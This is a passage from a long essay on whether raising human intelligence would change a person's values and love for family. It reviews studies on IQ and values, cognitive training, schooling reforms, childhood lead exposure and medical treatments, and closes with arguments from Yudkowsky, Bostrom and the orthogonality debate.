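Schwartz's questionnaire, which Van Bost and colleagues gave to people with brain injuries, measures values directly, whereas personality questionnaires mostly measure what people are like. PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* describes a study in which 15,552 Australian job applicants completed a version of Schwartz's questionnaire and took intelligence tests. Applicants with higher intelligence scores gave more weight to self-direction, benevolence and universalism, and less to security, tradition and conformity.

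The result for benevolence is the most relevant to love, because Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for the people one sees often. Universalism is concern for everyone and for nature. If greater intelligence reduced concern for others, more intelligent people should have valued both less.

However, job applicants have a reason to present themselves well, which can distort the link between their answers and their intelligence. Anglim and colleagues found that openness correlated 0.18 with intelligence when nothing depended on the answers, but only 0.06 when people were applying for jobs or in similar situations. The Australian applicants' values were more closely related to their verbal ability than to their abstract reasoning. Verbal ability depends heavily on reading and schooling, so some of the difference in values may come from what people have learned rather than how well they reason.

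A newer study seems to contradict the Australian one. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* describes research based on Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and purity. In two samples, people with higher cognitive ability endorsed these foundations less strongly, and the pattern was the same for men and women.

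Both results could be true, because researchers usually score Schwartz's questionnaire relative to each person's own average. Suppose Anna gives benevolence a 5 and every other value a 4, while Ben gives every value a 6. Anna gets the higher relative score for benevolence even though Ben rated it higher. Intelligent people might likewise rate most moral concerns lower than other people do and still put kindness near the top.

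Rating a value lower doesn't have to mean caring less about it. Someone who quickly thinks of exceptions may hesitate to agree with a sweeping statement about loyalty and still be a loyal friend.

Behavior is harder to explain away than answers on a questionnaire. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* reports on people who took ability tests when they enlisted in the military. Men who scored one standard deviation higher were 40% more likely to give to charity and 31% more likely to vote. If 10 in 100 men with average scores gave to charity, about 14 in 100 men who scored one standard deviation higher would give. The results for women were very similar.

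Some of this may be because people who do well on such tests often earn more. Giving to a distant cause also requires some idea of how the money helps, as in the earlier example of a grandmother and hungry children on another continent. The donors may care more about strangers than other people do, or they may care just as much and find it easier to act. We can't infer from either possibility how much they love their own children.

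### Family, schooling and social class

These correlations may be poor estimates of *a* in the earlier equation, the effect of cognitive capacity itself, because people who differ in IQ usually differ in many other ways. For example, a girl with highly educated parents may inherit genes that help her on tests, grow up among books and hear liberal opinions at dinner. She could become both clever and liberal without either trait causing the other.

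Following people from childhood removes part of the problem. Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, used data on 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. People with higher general intelligence at age 10 tended to hold more liberal and less traditional attitudes at 30. They were more opposed to racism, more supportive of working women, more socially liberal and more trusting of the democratic system. Deary and his colleagues call the association strong, and it was very similar for men and women.

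Attitudes at 30 cannot have changed test scores at 10, but parents could have affected both.

Educational qualifications accounted for part of the association, and occupational class accounted for none of it. A clever child may stay in education longer and pick up liberal attitudes from teachers and classmates, in which case intelligence would affect attitudes, but indirectly. A 50-year-old whose intelligence rose would not necessarily go back to university, so their attitudes might stay the same. Studies that measure intelligence only in adults have a further problem, because schooling itself raises IQ.

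Schoon and colleagues (2010), in *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment*, studied 8,804 people born in Britain in 1958. They examined how family background, intelligence at 11, education and occupation were related to attitudes at 33. Opposition to racism, social liberalism and support for gender equality were again correlated, but trust in politics was largely separate and related somewhat differently to the other variables. Which attitudes occur together as "liberal" may therefore depend on when people grew up, even within one country.

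### Comparing brothers and sisters

Siblings share parents, a home and often a school, so differences between them cannot come from anything they have in common. Suppose that in one family, a child with an IQ of 95 scores 40 on a scale of liberal attitudes and a sibling with an IQ of 105 scores 42. In a second family, a child with an IQ of 115 scores 60 and a sibling with an IQ of 125 scores 62.

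Within each family, a gap of 10 IQ points goes with a gap of 2 points in liberalism score, or 0.2 for each IQ point. The second family's average IQ and average liberalism score are both 20 points higher than the first family's, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that each IQ point adds 1 point of liberalism. Four fifths of that apparent effect comes from something else that differs between the families.

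*Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to more than 300 biological and adoptive families. The researchers measured IQ and calculated two polygenic scores, one for cognitive performance and one for how far people go in education. A polygenic score adds up the small associations between many genetic variants and a trait.

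Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so full siblings' genetic scores differ by chance, not because their parents were richer or more liberal. Comparing siblings' genetic scores therefore comes closer to an experiment than comparing their IQs, which illness or a bad school can also affect.

IQ and the genetic scores both predicted political beliefs. Edwards said in PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism* that the sibling with the higher score tends to be more liberal. Family background is therefore much less likely to explain the whole link between intelligence and politics.

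The comparison between siblings doesn't prove that intelligence itself changes political beliefs. Edwards pointed out that some of the genetic variants may not cause higher intelligence. A variant that makes children more curious, for instance, could raise their test scores and also draw them to unfamiliar political ideas. The genetic score for education probably also reflects traits that keep people in school for other reasons, such as persistence. And a sister with a higher score may spend more years at university, so comparing siblings doesn't separate the effects of reasoning ability from those of schooling.

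### Political attitudes and personal values

Even if intelligence makes people more liberal, it may not change their personal values. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz describes values as the criteria people use to evaluate actions, people and events. A person's attitude toward a policy depends on both their values and what they believe the policy will do.

Deary and colleagues measured support for working women, which people with the same values can disagree on because they disagree about a fact. Two sisters may both want children to be happy, but only one thinks that children suffer when their mothers have jobs. If she read good evidence that the children do well and changed her mind about working mothers, she would still care about children as much as before.

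Attitudes to race are harder to classify. A man may distrust immigrants because he believes false crime statistics, or he may think that their suffering matters less than his neighbours'. Correcting the statistics would change the first attitude but not the second. The Australian finding on universalism suggests that more and less intelligent people differ partly in whose welfare they think counts. But neither a liberal attitude nor a high score for universalism shows that someone cares less about their family.

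### Differences between people and changes in one person

Within the ordinary range of IQ, people with higher and lower scores differ very little in kindness, warmth and conscientiousness, so it is implausible that high intelligence and love are incompatible. But we can't infer from this what would happen to one person whose intelligence changed.

People who type fast usually make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice. But anyone who tries to type faster than usual will probably make more mistakes. Speed and accuracy are therefore positively correlated across people but negatively correlated within a person.

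Something similar could happen with intelligence and attachment. A woman who has always had an IQ of 130 was already that intelligent when she chose her husband, friends and work. A woman whose IQ rises from 100 to 130 at 40 already has a husband and friends. She may find that she now shares fewer interests with them, or she may understand them better and become closer to them. None of the studies in this section followed anyone through a change like this.

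Personality scores also measure how affectionate people are, but not whom they love. If a man stopped loving his wife and came to love someone else just as much, his warmth score could stay the same.

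## Values when a person's cognition improves

The ideal experiment would measure people's intelligence and values before and after greatly raising their intelligence, but no one has done this. However, training programmes, extra schooling, cleaner air and medical treatment have all raised people's cognitive capacity or kept it from falling, and some researchers have also recorded personality, attitudes or behaviour.

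Restoration brings cognitive capacity up to a healthy level, usually one the person has had before. Prevention keeps it from falling, and enhancement raises it above a healthy starting point. A man whose IQ drops from 100 to 85 during an illness and then returns to 100 has gained 15 points, and so has a healthy man who goes from 100 to 115. But only the first man's brain is returning to a state it has been in before, one in which he already loved his wife.

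### Two training programmes

Jackson, Hill and colleagues (2012), in *Can an old dog learn (and want to experience) new tricks?*, gave older adults 16 weeks of training in inductive reasoning, finding a pattern in examples and using it to work out what comes next. Memory Key's *Cognitive training for older adults can also change a personality trait* describes the programme. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people aged 60 to 94 to the training or a waiting list. Some of the training problems were series of letters or numbers, and others involved everyday tasks such as reading a bus schedule. The training group also solved crosswords and Sudoku, which the researchers matched to each person's performance the week before. They spent an average of 11.4 hours a week on the problems and puzzles, about 180 hours in total.

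The trained group's reasoning improved, and their openness rose moderately compared with that of people on the waiting list. At first sight, this suggests that better reasoning makes people care more about ideas, since more intelligent people also tend to be more open.

However, Memory Key reports that the rise in openness was independent of the improvement in reasoning. If better reasoning had caused the change, the people whose reasoning improved most should also have become the most open, and they did not. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the gradually harder puzzles made participants more confident in their abilities. Someone who has always thought she was bad at puzzles may enjoy them more once she finds she can do them, even if her reasoning hasn't improved much.

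The waiting list was also a weak comparison, because people on it did not visit the laboratory every week and could not win a raffle or see their name on a bulletin board for putting in enough hours. A group that spent 180 hours in a book club might have become just as open. The training had no significant effect on the other four broad traits, including agreeableness.

A longer programme produced a different result. In *Long-term effects of an extensive cognitive training on personality development*, Sander, Schmiedek and colleagues (2017) studied 204 people who practised memory and speed tasks for at least an hour a day, over about 100 days. Half were in their twenties or just past 30, and half were between 65 and 80. Another 86 people of similar ages did no training. All 290 filled in a personality questionnaire before the training, and 238 did so again two years after it.

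Neither openness nor any of the narrower traits that make it up changed more in the trained group than in the other group. Training also made no difference to agreeableness, extraversion or emotional stability.

| | Jackson and colleagues | Sander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people practised | Reasoning, crosswords and Sudoku | Memory and mental speed |
| Difficulty | Adjusted every week | Adjusted once, at the start |
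| Assignment to groups | Random | Control group filled after the training group |
| Personality test after training | Within about 5 weeks | After 2 years |
| Change in openness | Moderate rise | No effect |

The two results are compatible. Training may make people more open for only a few weeks. Sander and colleagues can't tell, because they did not measure personality immediately after the training. The effect may also be limited to reasoning tasks, or to tasks that keep getting harder. And their study was too small to rule out small effects. By a rough calculation, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in how much the two groups changed, and it would usually have missed a difference half that size.

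Most people become more conscientious as they get older, but the trained group's conscientiousness unexpectedly rose less than the control group's. Dependability increased in both groups, though less in the trained group, whose orderliness stayed about the same while the control group's increased.

This finding may well be due to chance, though someone who fears that intelligence erodes duty could cite it. Sander and colleagues tested 13 narrower traits. If training affected none of them and the results were independent, there would still be about a 49% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. Sander and colleagues did not predict the finding and say it needs replication, and the earlier training study found nothing like it. Even if the finding is real, the trained group did not become less dependable than it was before training.

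### An extra year of school

School raises test scores more reliably than brain training does. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. People with higher IQs also tend to stay in school longer, so the paper included only studies that tried to remove this effect. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* (2024) summarises the results for different stages of education.

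| Comparison | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| Children who started school a year earlier because of their date of birth | 5.23 IQ points |
| People who had to stay in school a year longer | 2.06 IQ points |
| People with the same earlier test score, one of whom spent an extra year in higher education | 1.20 IQ points |

The last estimate is the least trustworthy, because a test score depends partly on luck. Two students might both score 110 at 18, even though one usually scores 115 and was tired that day, while the other usually scores 105 and guessed well. The first is more likely to go to university. If only the first goes, and they score 115 and 105 when tested again at 30, a researcher who assumes they started out equal will attribute the difference to university.

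Changes in the law are a better test, because they keep people in school who would otherwise have left. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study that compared IQ scores that the army recorded for over 100,000 men at about age 19. Each extra year of school raised IQ by an average of 3.7 points. If both extra years had the same effect, a boy who would have left after seven years gained about 7 points from the reform.

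Similar laws seem to have changed attitudes. The political scientists Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall studied six school reforms in five Western European countries. They found that people who stayed in secondary school at least a year longer because of the reforms were less opposed to immigration decades later. Since the law required the extra schooling, this can't be explained by tolerant teenagers choosing to stay in school.

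The IQ gain from school is probably too small to explain much of the increase in tolerance. A gain of 3.7 points is about 0.25 standard deviations. If attitudes to immigrants correlated with IQ as strongly as openness does (about 0.20), this gain would shift them by 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05 standard deviations, which few surveys could detect.

Schools can also affect attitudes through teachers, classmates and history lessons. A longer education can lead to a better job, and someone with a secure job has less reason to fear losing it to an immigrant. Some of these changes affect what people believe about immigrants rather than whether they care about them.

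Even the gain in IQ may consist partly of knowledge. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, the main purpose of school is to teach specific knowledge and skills. That knowledge can improve reasoning by giving people better strategies, and the mental effort that school demands may also develop the brain. But pupils also get better at taking tests. A pupil who learns to skip hard questions and return to them later will score higher without being better at solving new problems.

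Researchers could separate these effects by comparing pupils who got an extra year of mathematics with pupils who got an extra year of history. If both groups gained the same number of IQ points but only the history pupils became more tolerant, the history lessons would be the likely cause.

Some studies of school reforms have measured wellbeing instead of attitudes. *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income* reports that people scored higher on an intelligence test after Britain raised its school-leaving age, but found little evidence of a change in how satisfied they felt. We can learn little about values from this either way, because someone can come to care about different things without becoming more or less happy, and can become much happier while still loving the same people.

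### Lead in childhood

Lead exposure is much more like a brain injury than education is, because lead damages the developing nervous system. For decades most cars burned leaded petrol, so children breathed in lead. Their exposure fell when governments phased out the fuel. If lead lowers both intelligence and concern for others, removing it should protect both.

In *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits*, Reuben, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) followed people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Of these, 579 gave blood samples at age 11. Their average lead level was 11 micrograms per decilitre, and about 94% were above 5, the level at which American health officials later recommended clinical attention. When the participants were 26, 32 and 38, the researchers asked people who knew them well to describe their personalities.

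The table gives the difference in each trait, in standard deviations, for every extra 5 micrograms of lead, after accounting for sex, social class, the mother's IQ and mental illness in the family.

| Trait | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.03 |
| Agreeableness | −0.09 | −0.18 to −0.01 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | −0.17 to 0.004 |
| Openness | −0.07 | −0.17 to 0.03 |
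| Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad) | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |

These differences are small. If we ranked 100 people by agreeableness, someone in the middle would drop about four places with 5 more micrograms of lead.

The Dunedin study is more convincing than most because it didn't rely on participants' views of themselves and because lead levels in Dunedin were unrelated to social class. Elsewhere, poorer children have often been exposed to more lead, and *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* warns that differences in wealth may explain some of the harm that other studies attribute to lead. The Dunedin study is still observational, and it measured lead only once, so it can't prove that lead caused the differences.

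Suppose that it did. The lower IQ could then be what made people less conscientious, or lead could have changed the two separately. The numbers favour the second explanation. Reuben and colleagues report that the associations with personality were similar in size to the one between lead and IQ in the same group, with a correlation of roughly 0.08. If lead worked only by lowering IQ, we could get its effect on conscientiousness by multiplying two steps:

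effect of lead on conscientiousness = (effect of lead on IQ) × (effect of IQ on conscientiousness)

If the effect on the left side of the equation is 0.14 and the first step is 0.08, the second step must be 1.75. A person who lost 15 IQ points would then become 1.75 standard deviations less conscientious, falling from the middle of the population to about the lowest 4%. Even with the smallest effect in the confidence interval, 0.03, the second step would be almost 0.4. Yet conscientiousness and intelligence are roughly uncorrelated among healthy people.

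This calculation is rough, because the link between lead and IQ is an estimate and a loss of intelligence might affect a person more than comparisons between people suggest. The argument is also weaker for agreeableness, because the confidence interval for that trait almost reaches zero. But it would be strange if losing one or two IQ points made people noticeably less conscientious when a natural difference of 15 points does not.

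Lead has other ways to change personality. *Impact of in utero airborne lead exposure on long-run adult socio-economic outcomes* summarises research in which lead lowered test scores, altered brain structure, and caused depression, anxiety, aggression and attention problems. Brain scans of Cincinnati adults who had been in a lead study since infancy showed that those exposed to more lead as children had less grey matter, especially in the frontal lobes. Lead changes both cognitive capacity and the evaluative circuits, so we can't work out *a* in the earlier equation from lead's total effect on personality.

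Some of the change may come from how parents treat the child rather than directly from the brain. The Dunedin children with more lead in their blood were already more hyperactive at 11. Reuben and colleagues suggest that a restless child may provoke harsh parenting, which could make the child anxious later. A boy whose father shouts at him every day may grow up less trusting for reasons unrelated to his IQ.

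None of this shows that lead stops people from loving their families. The closest measure of concern for others comes from the Cincinnati group, in which young adults who had been exposed to more lead scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits such as self-centredness and impulsivity. But *The association between lead exposure and crime*, a review, describes a New Zealand study that linked lead in later childhood to criminal convictions in general but not to violent offences. If lead had severely damaged people's concern for others, we might expect more violence, though violent crime is rare enough that a study could miss a small increase.

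### Removing lead from petrol

In *The impact of childhood lead exposure on adult personality*, Schwaba, Bleidorn and colleagues (2021) studied what happened when lead exposure fell. They linked old records of lead in the air to personality questionnaires from over 1.5 million people who grew up in 269 American counties and 37 European countries. American adults from counties with more lead were less agreeable and less conscientious, and the younger adults among them were also more neurotic. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for age and social class.

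They then used the Clean Air Act of 1970, which led the United States to phase out leaded petrol, as a natural experiment. Lead levels started falling in different years in different counties. People born after lead levels began to fall in their county grew up to be more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than people born before.

That is what we would expect if removing lead protected personality, but Schwaba and colleagues could not distinguish it from an ordinary difference between generations. Someone born in 1985 breathed less lead than someone born in the same town in 1965, but also had different teachers, watched different television and grew up in a different economy. Any of these might make people more agreeable.

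The air changed in other ways too. Fraas, Lutter and colleagues (2024), in *What Are the Effects of Early-Childhood Exposure to Environmental Lead on Personality?*, point out that children's environments differ in so many ways that the effect of any one is hard to isolate. They therefore try to separate the effect of lead from that of fine particles, which also pollute the air, and account for lasting differences between counties and between generations.

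The natural experiment compares people whom lead harmed more with people it harmed less, so it tests the effect of preventing harm. People born later were exposed to less lead from the start; they did not become kinder when it disappeared. Although exposure rose and then fell, the study therefore doesn't show anyone's personality changing in both directions.

A few studies of adults come closer to showing a reversal. Reuben and colleagues cite research on people exposed to lead at work, who reported feeling angrier, more tense and more depressed than other workers. These symptoms seemed to improve when their exposure fell. A father who comes home less angry may be much kinder to his children, but he probably loved them all along. His mood could recover without any change in his intelligence or values.

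### Stimulants for attention disorders

Stimulant drugs are a more direct way to improve cognition in one person. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) makes it hard to concentrate, sit still and resist impulses. Many people with ADHD take methylphenidate (Ritalin). It takes effect within about an hour, and a standard tablet wears off after a few hours. Children on the drug usually concentrate better and are less restless, and they make smaller gains on tests of memory and self-control.

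Parents and teachers often find that a child on methylphenidate is also easier to get along with. For example, a boy who used to snatch his sister's toys might now wait his turn. He may always have wanted to be fair to her but lacked the self-control, so his better behavior an hour after a dose doesn't necessarily mean that he has come to love her more.

Methylphenidate also affects motivation, not just attention and reasoning, because it slows the removal of the chemical messengers dopamine and noradrenaline. Dopamine drugs restored KD's drive and made some people with Parkinson's disease gamble, but didn't make any of them more intelligent. If a child on a stimulant starts to care about schoolwork, the drug could have improved their concentration or simply made the work feel more rewarding.

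Some parents instead say that their child seems flat or withdrawn on the drug, particularly at a high dose. This resembles the drug side effect in the earlier model. It usually passes when the drug wears off or the doctor lowers the dose, so parents have good reason to blame the drug rather than the child's improved concentration.

Because the drug's effect is brief, researchers could test the same child many times with the drug and with a placebo. They could measure concentration, ask the child to share a reward with a brother or a stranger, and see whether generosity rises on the days when concentration does. If generosity rose just as much on days when the drug had not helped concentration, better concentration would not explain the change.

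### Treating intellectual disability

Early treatment of phenylketonuria (PKU) makes a far larger difference to cognition than any schooling or training. People with this inherited disease cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins, so it builds up in the blood and damages the developing brain. Without treatment, most children with PKU become severely intellectually disabled. Those who start a special diet in the first weeks of life usually grow up with an IQ in the normal range, which can be more than 50 points higher than it would be without treatment.

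People who never received the diet often have severe behavioural problems as well, including aggression and hyperactivity. Treatment therefore protects both intelligence and social behaviour. But high phenylalanine also reduces how much dopamine the brain makes, so PKU has the same problem as lead exposure, which is that one cause affects both reasoning and motivation.

A child treated for PKU is also a poor comparison for an adult who becomes more intelligent, because treatment begins before the baby has formed an attachment to anyone. We can learn from such cases how brain chemistry affects the values a person develops, but not whether a woman of 40 would keep loving her husband if her IQ rose. The same is true of lead exposure, which does most of its harm in early childhood.

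Treating adults would avoid this problem. In 2021 Elizabeth Berry-Kravis and her colleagues published a trial of an experimental drug in 30 men with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. Each man took the drug for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. The men did better on tests of reading and vocabulary while they took the drug, and caregivers thought the men's language and daily functioning improved.

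The trial included only 30 men, too few to settle whether the drug works. A change in attachment would also be hard to recognise. A man who learns more words may tell his mother for the first time that he missed her while she was away. She might feel that he has grown closer to her, when he had missed her just as much before but could not say so.

### Restoration, prevention and enhancement

The cases differ in what kind of change they involve:

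| Cause of the change | Who changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Adults aged 60 to 94 | Partly restoration, if their reasoning had declined with age |
| Memory and speed training | Healthy adults aged 20 to 31 | Enhancement |
| Extra schooling | Healthy children and teenagers | Enhancement, within the ordinary range |
| Less lead | Young children | Prevention |
| Stimulants | People with ADHD | Restoration toward a typical level |
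| Diet for PKU | Newborn babies | Prevention |
| Experimental drug for fragile X syndrome | Men with intellectual disability | Restoration toward a typical level |

The distinction matters because opposite-direction symmetry and any-change symmetry make different predictions only about enhancement. If losing 15 IQ points weakens a mother's love for her son, both predict that regaining them would strengthen it. If she then gained 15 more, opposite-direction symmetry predicts that her love would grow further, while any-change symmetry predicts that it would weaken again.

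Cases of recovery therefore can't show which of the two claims is right, because a patient who becomes warmer as his thinking recovers fits both. Studying more such patients wouldn't help. To test any-change symmetry, researchers need healthy people whose cognition improves beyond their own baseline.

Of the people in these studies, the younger adults whom Sander and colleagues followed came closest to a general gain in cognitive capacity. After 100 days of training, they had improved at reasoning and at remembering events, not just at the tasks they had practised, and some of this improvement lasted two years. The older adults did not gain these broader abilities. If a gain in capacity disturbed personality, training should have changed the younger adults in ways that it did not change the older ones. But the effect of training on personality did not differ by age, and training did not make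 either group less agreeable.

This is mild evidence against any-change symmetry for small gains. A disturbance might appear only when the gain is much larger. The participants also described themselves in the questionnaire, and Sander and colleagues recommend that future studies ask other people as well. If one of the young men had grown cooler toward his girlfriend, she would probably have noticed before he did.

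## Predictions for very large gains in intelligence

People who hope to amplify human intelligence want far larger gains than any training programme or extra year of school has produced. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt calls an increase "strong" if it adds something like 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take someone from average to genius. No healthy adult has gained that much, so predictions about whether such a person would still love their family have to rely on arguments, which differ even on the direction in which values would change.

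### Brain parts that depend on each other

In a 2009 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, said he expected attempts to upgrade the brain to go wrong. He argued that the brain's parts evolved to suit each other, which is also the reasoning behind any-change symmetry. If a gene or a drug makes one part larger or more active, its signals become stronger relative to the rest, and the person's emotional balance may shift. If this happens gradually, the person may not notice that what they want has changed.

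Yudkowsky also worries that the risks accumulate. If each alteration to the brain has a 95% chance of leaving a person's values unchanged, and the risks are independent, the chance that 20 alterations will leave them unchanged is about 36% (0.95²⁰). Yudkowsky suspects that later alterations would be riskier than earlier ones, because each takes the brain further from the conditions in which it evolved.

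He supports this with the example of psychosis, in which a chemical imbalance so subtle that researchers struggle to find it can convince a student that everyone around them is part of a conspiracy. This shows that some small changes to the brain have terrible effects, but not that most do. Healthy adults' brains differ in volume by hundreds of millilitres, yet most of them are sane.

His other main example is Williams syndrome, a rare condition in which a short stretch of chromosome 7 is missing. People with it usually have an intellectual disability and great trouble with shapes and arithmetic, but they talk readily, and as children they approach strangers without the usual fear. Yudkowsky draws on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who noted that the back of the brain is unusually small in Williams syndrome while the frontal lobes are spared. Deacon proposed that the frontal lobes are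 too large relative to the rest of the brain, so their signals, including some social emotions, dominate. If so, enlarging a healthy person's frontal lobes might cause a similar imbalance.

Later research supports only part of this account. Brain scans do show less tissue in regions that handle shapes and space. But in 2005, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and his colleagues scanned people with Williams syndrome and found that the amygdala responded unusually weakly to threatening faces. The orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area that normally helps regulate the amygdala, also did not interact with it in the usual way. This suggests that the frontal lobes have too little influence over social fear rather than too much. Deacon's account also overstates the verbal gift. Children with Williams syndrome usually start talking late, and their language is strong only compared with their other abilities.

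Meyer-Lindenberg and his colleagues chose participants with normal intelligence, so low intelligence can't explain what they found. Particular genes may matter more. Some people have an extra copy of the stretch of chromosome that is missing in Williams syndrome, and they are often socially anxious instead of fearless. Both conditions tend to lower intelligence, but they have opposite effects on social behaviour.

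Williams syndrome is good evidence that a physical change can alter how people feel about others, but it is a poor model of a gain in intelligence. It is also a doubtful example of increased love, because a girl who hugs strangers may be no more attached to her mother than other girls are.

Many of the changes Yudkowsky fears already occur naturally, which is a serious problem for his argument. Someone born with an IQ of 145 has a brain that differs from the average one in many ways at once, and the comparisons between people gave no sign that such people are unusually cold. The parts of a brain also adjust to each other as a child grows. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a young child's brain to stop severe seizures, and many of these children still learn to walk and talk. But a 40-year-old's brain has done most of its growing, so this evidence is much more reassuring about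 a child born with unusual genes than about an adult whose brain changes quickly.

### Why evolution has not already done it

Yudkowsky's worry applies to almost any change to the brain. A test from Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, is more selective. They compare evolution to a superb engineer and ask of each proposed enhancement why humans have not already evolved to be that way. If nobody can answer, the improvement probably has a hidden cost. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, restate the test and allow three kinds of answer:

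| Answer | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tradeoffs | The change cost our ancestors more than it would cost us | A brain that burns more calories |
| Evolutionary incapacity | Evolution could not produce the change, or has not had time | Silicon chips that help neurons compute |
| Value discordance | The change is good for people but does not help them leave more descendants | Contraception |

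The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. A larger brain also makes birth more dangerous. Hunter-gatherers often went hungry and had no surgeons, whereas many people now have plenty of food and can have a caesarean. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy would therefore pass the test.

Evolution is also slow, so a useful gene could easily be rare simply because it is new. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed.

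Other enhancements are harder to justify. Stimulants such as modafinil let people sleep less, but sleep does more than save energy, and researchers don't fully understand its other functions. Until they do, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution.

A treatment can pass the test and still change values, which is a problem for someone worried about its effect on love. Passing requires explaining why evolution didn't already produce the gain in intelligence, not what else the treatment would do. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be worth trading some sense of smell or direction for better abstract reasoning, which is more useful in modern life. If a treatment instead took some of the brain's capacity for reading faces, an accountant might do very well at work but no longer notice when his wife was upset.

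*human intelligence may be alignment-limited* suggests that human intelligence stopped rising because further gains would have made people drift too far from the goals that evolution gave them. A rival hypothesis is that high intelligence requires unusually precise genes, which random mutations keep damaging. This second hypothesis is much less alarming, because correcting harmful mutations might then raise intelligence without changing people's values.

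But a person can drift from evolution's goals without drifting from her own. A woman who would rather study number theory than have children has drifted from evolution's goals, even if she has loved number theory all her life. Even if the first hypothesis is entirely true, it gives her no reason to fear that a higher IQ would make her stop loving anyone.

tsvibt reverses the burden of proof with Bostrom's "reversal test". tsvibt applies it to the risk of human extinction, but it works for love too. If someone thinks that raising everyone's intelligence would weaken love, would lowering it strengthen love? If not, they must explain why the present level happens to be the best one, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Believers in any-change symmetry do have an explanation, because they think that each person's brain is adjusted to its own usual level, whether that is an IQ of 85 or 130.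 The test is a fair challenge to people who have no such explanation, but it doesn't refute those who do.

### Values that lose their object

A large gain in intelligence could change some of a person's values even if it did not damage the brain's evaluative circuits, because some values depend on beliefs, and a more intelligent person would understand the world differently.

Suppose Ruth loves God, prays every morning and gives money to the poor. Her intelligence rises, she reads a lot of history and philosophy, and she concludes there is no God. She stops praying, because she prayed to speak to God and now thinks nobody is listening. If she gave to the poor only because God commanded it, she may stop giving too. In both cases, she has given up something she valued only as a means. If she cared about the poor themselves, she will probably keep giving.

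Her love of God is different, because God was not a means to anything else. This value has lost its object. Ammann's box-of-chocolates test can help show what has changed. If Ruth came to believe again and her love returned at once, then her capacity to love God had survived and only her belief had changed. Still, while she doesn't believe, she has lost something she cared about for its own sake, and telling her that her values are the same would be misleading.

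Learning quantum mechanics changes a person's picture of the world at least as much as losing a religion does. Students learn that the theory of matter gives probabilities where they expected definite facts, and that particles don't behave like tiny balls. Yet they don't usually love their parents less afterward. That love depends on their parents existing, and although the theory changes what students think their parents are made of, it's hard to think of a discovery in physics that would make them doubt their parents exist. Whether a discovery changes a value therefore depends less on how fundamental the discovery is than on whether it contradicts something the value depends on.

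People love someone partly for qualities they believe that person has, though. A more intelligent wife may realise that her husband borrows his best jokes, or that he has lied to her about money for years. The first discovery probably won't matter, but the second might end the marriage. She might also realise that his bad temper is a sign of pain, and become kinder to him.

Philosophical arguments could threaten a value even if the thing valued exists. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments meant to undermine moral beliefs by explaining how they evolved. For example, parents may believe that their own children matter more than other people's because ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. Parents would believe this whether or not it was true, so perhaps they shouldn't trust the belief. Dale and Saad focus mainly on how such arguments might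 affect AI systems, but they note that people who accepted the arguments would have reason to revise their own values drastically.

A person may accept such an argument without feeling any differently. Biologists who can explain parental love in terms of genes still worry when their children are late home. Arguments seem more likely to change an ideal, such as patriotism, than an attachment to a particular child, because a person holds an ideal partly for reasons and can give it up if they come to reject those reasons. Nobody has seen how someone with an IQ of 200 would respond, but a convincing argument would make them stop loving their daughter only if it also changed how they felt.

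Understanding can also make people feel strongly about things that did not move them before. tsvibt gives the example of a needle that has just been in the arm of someone with HIV. A virus is invisible and abstract, but anyone who understands infection feels immediate fear when that needle comes near. They already wanted to stay healthy, and they now know that the needle is a threat to their health. Similarly, a clearer understanding of a distant famine might make it more upsetting.

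### Intelligence as a servant of any goal

People have long disputed whether better understanding tends to improve values. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant person could devote their life to curing malaria or to collecting bottle tops, and greater intelligence would help them with either.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* opposes this view with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday, even though agony hurts him as much on Tuesdays as on any other day. The essay argues that if he became fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference and start to care about Tuesdays. It also argues that if there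 are moral facts, a good enough reasoner should discover them, as they would mathematical facts, and then act on them. The author is about 85% confident that there are moral facts but puts the odds that the orthogonality thesis is true near 50%.

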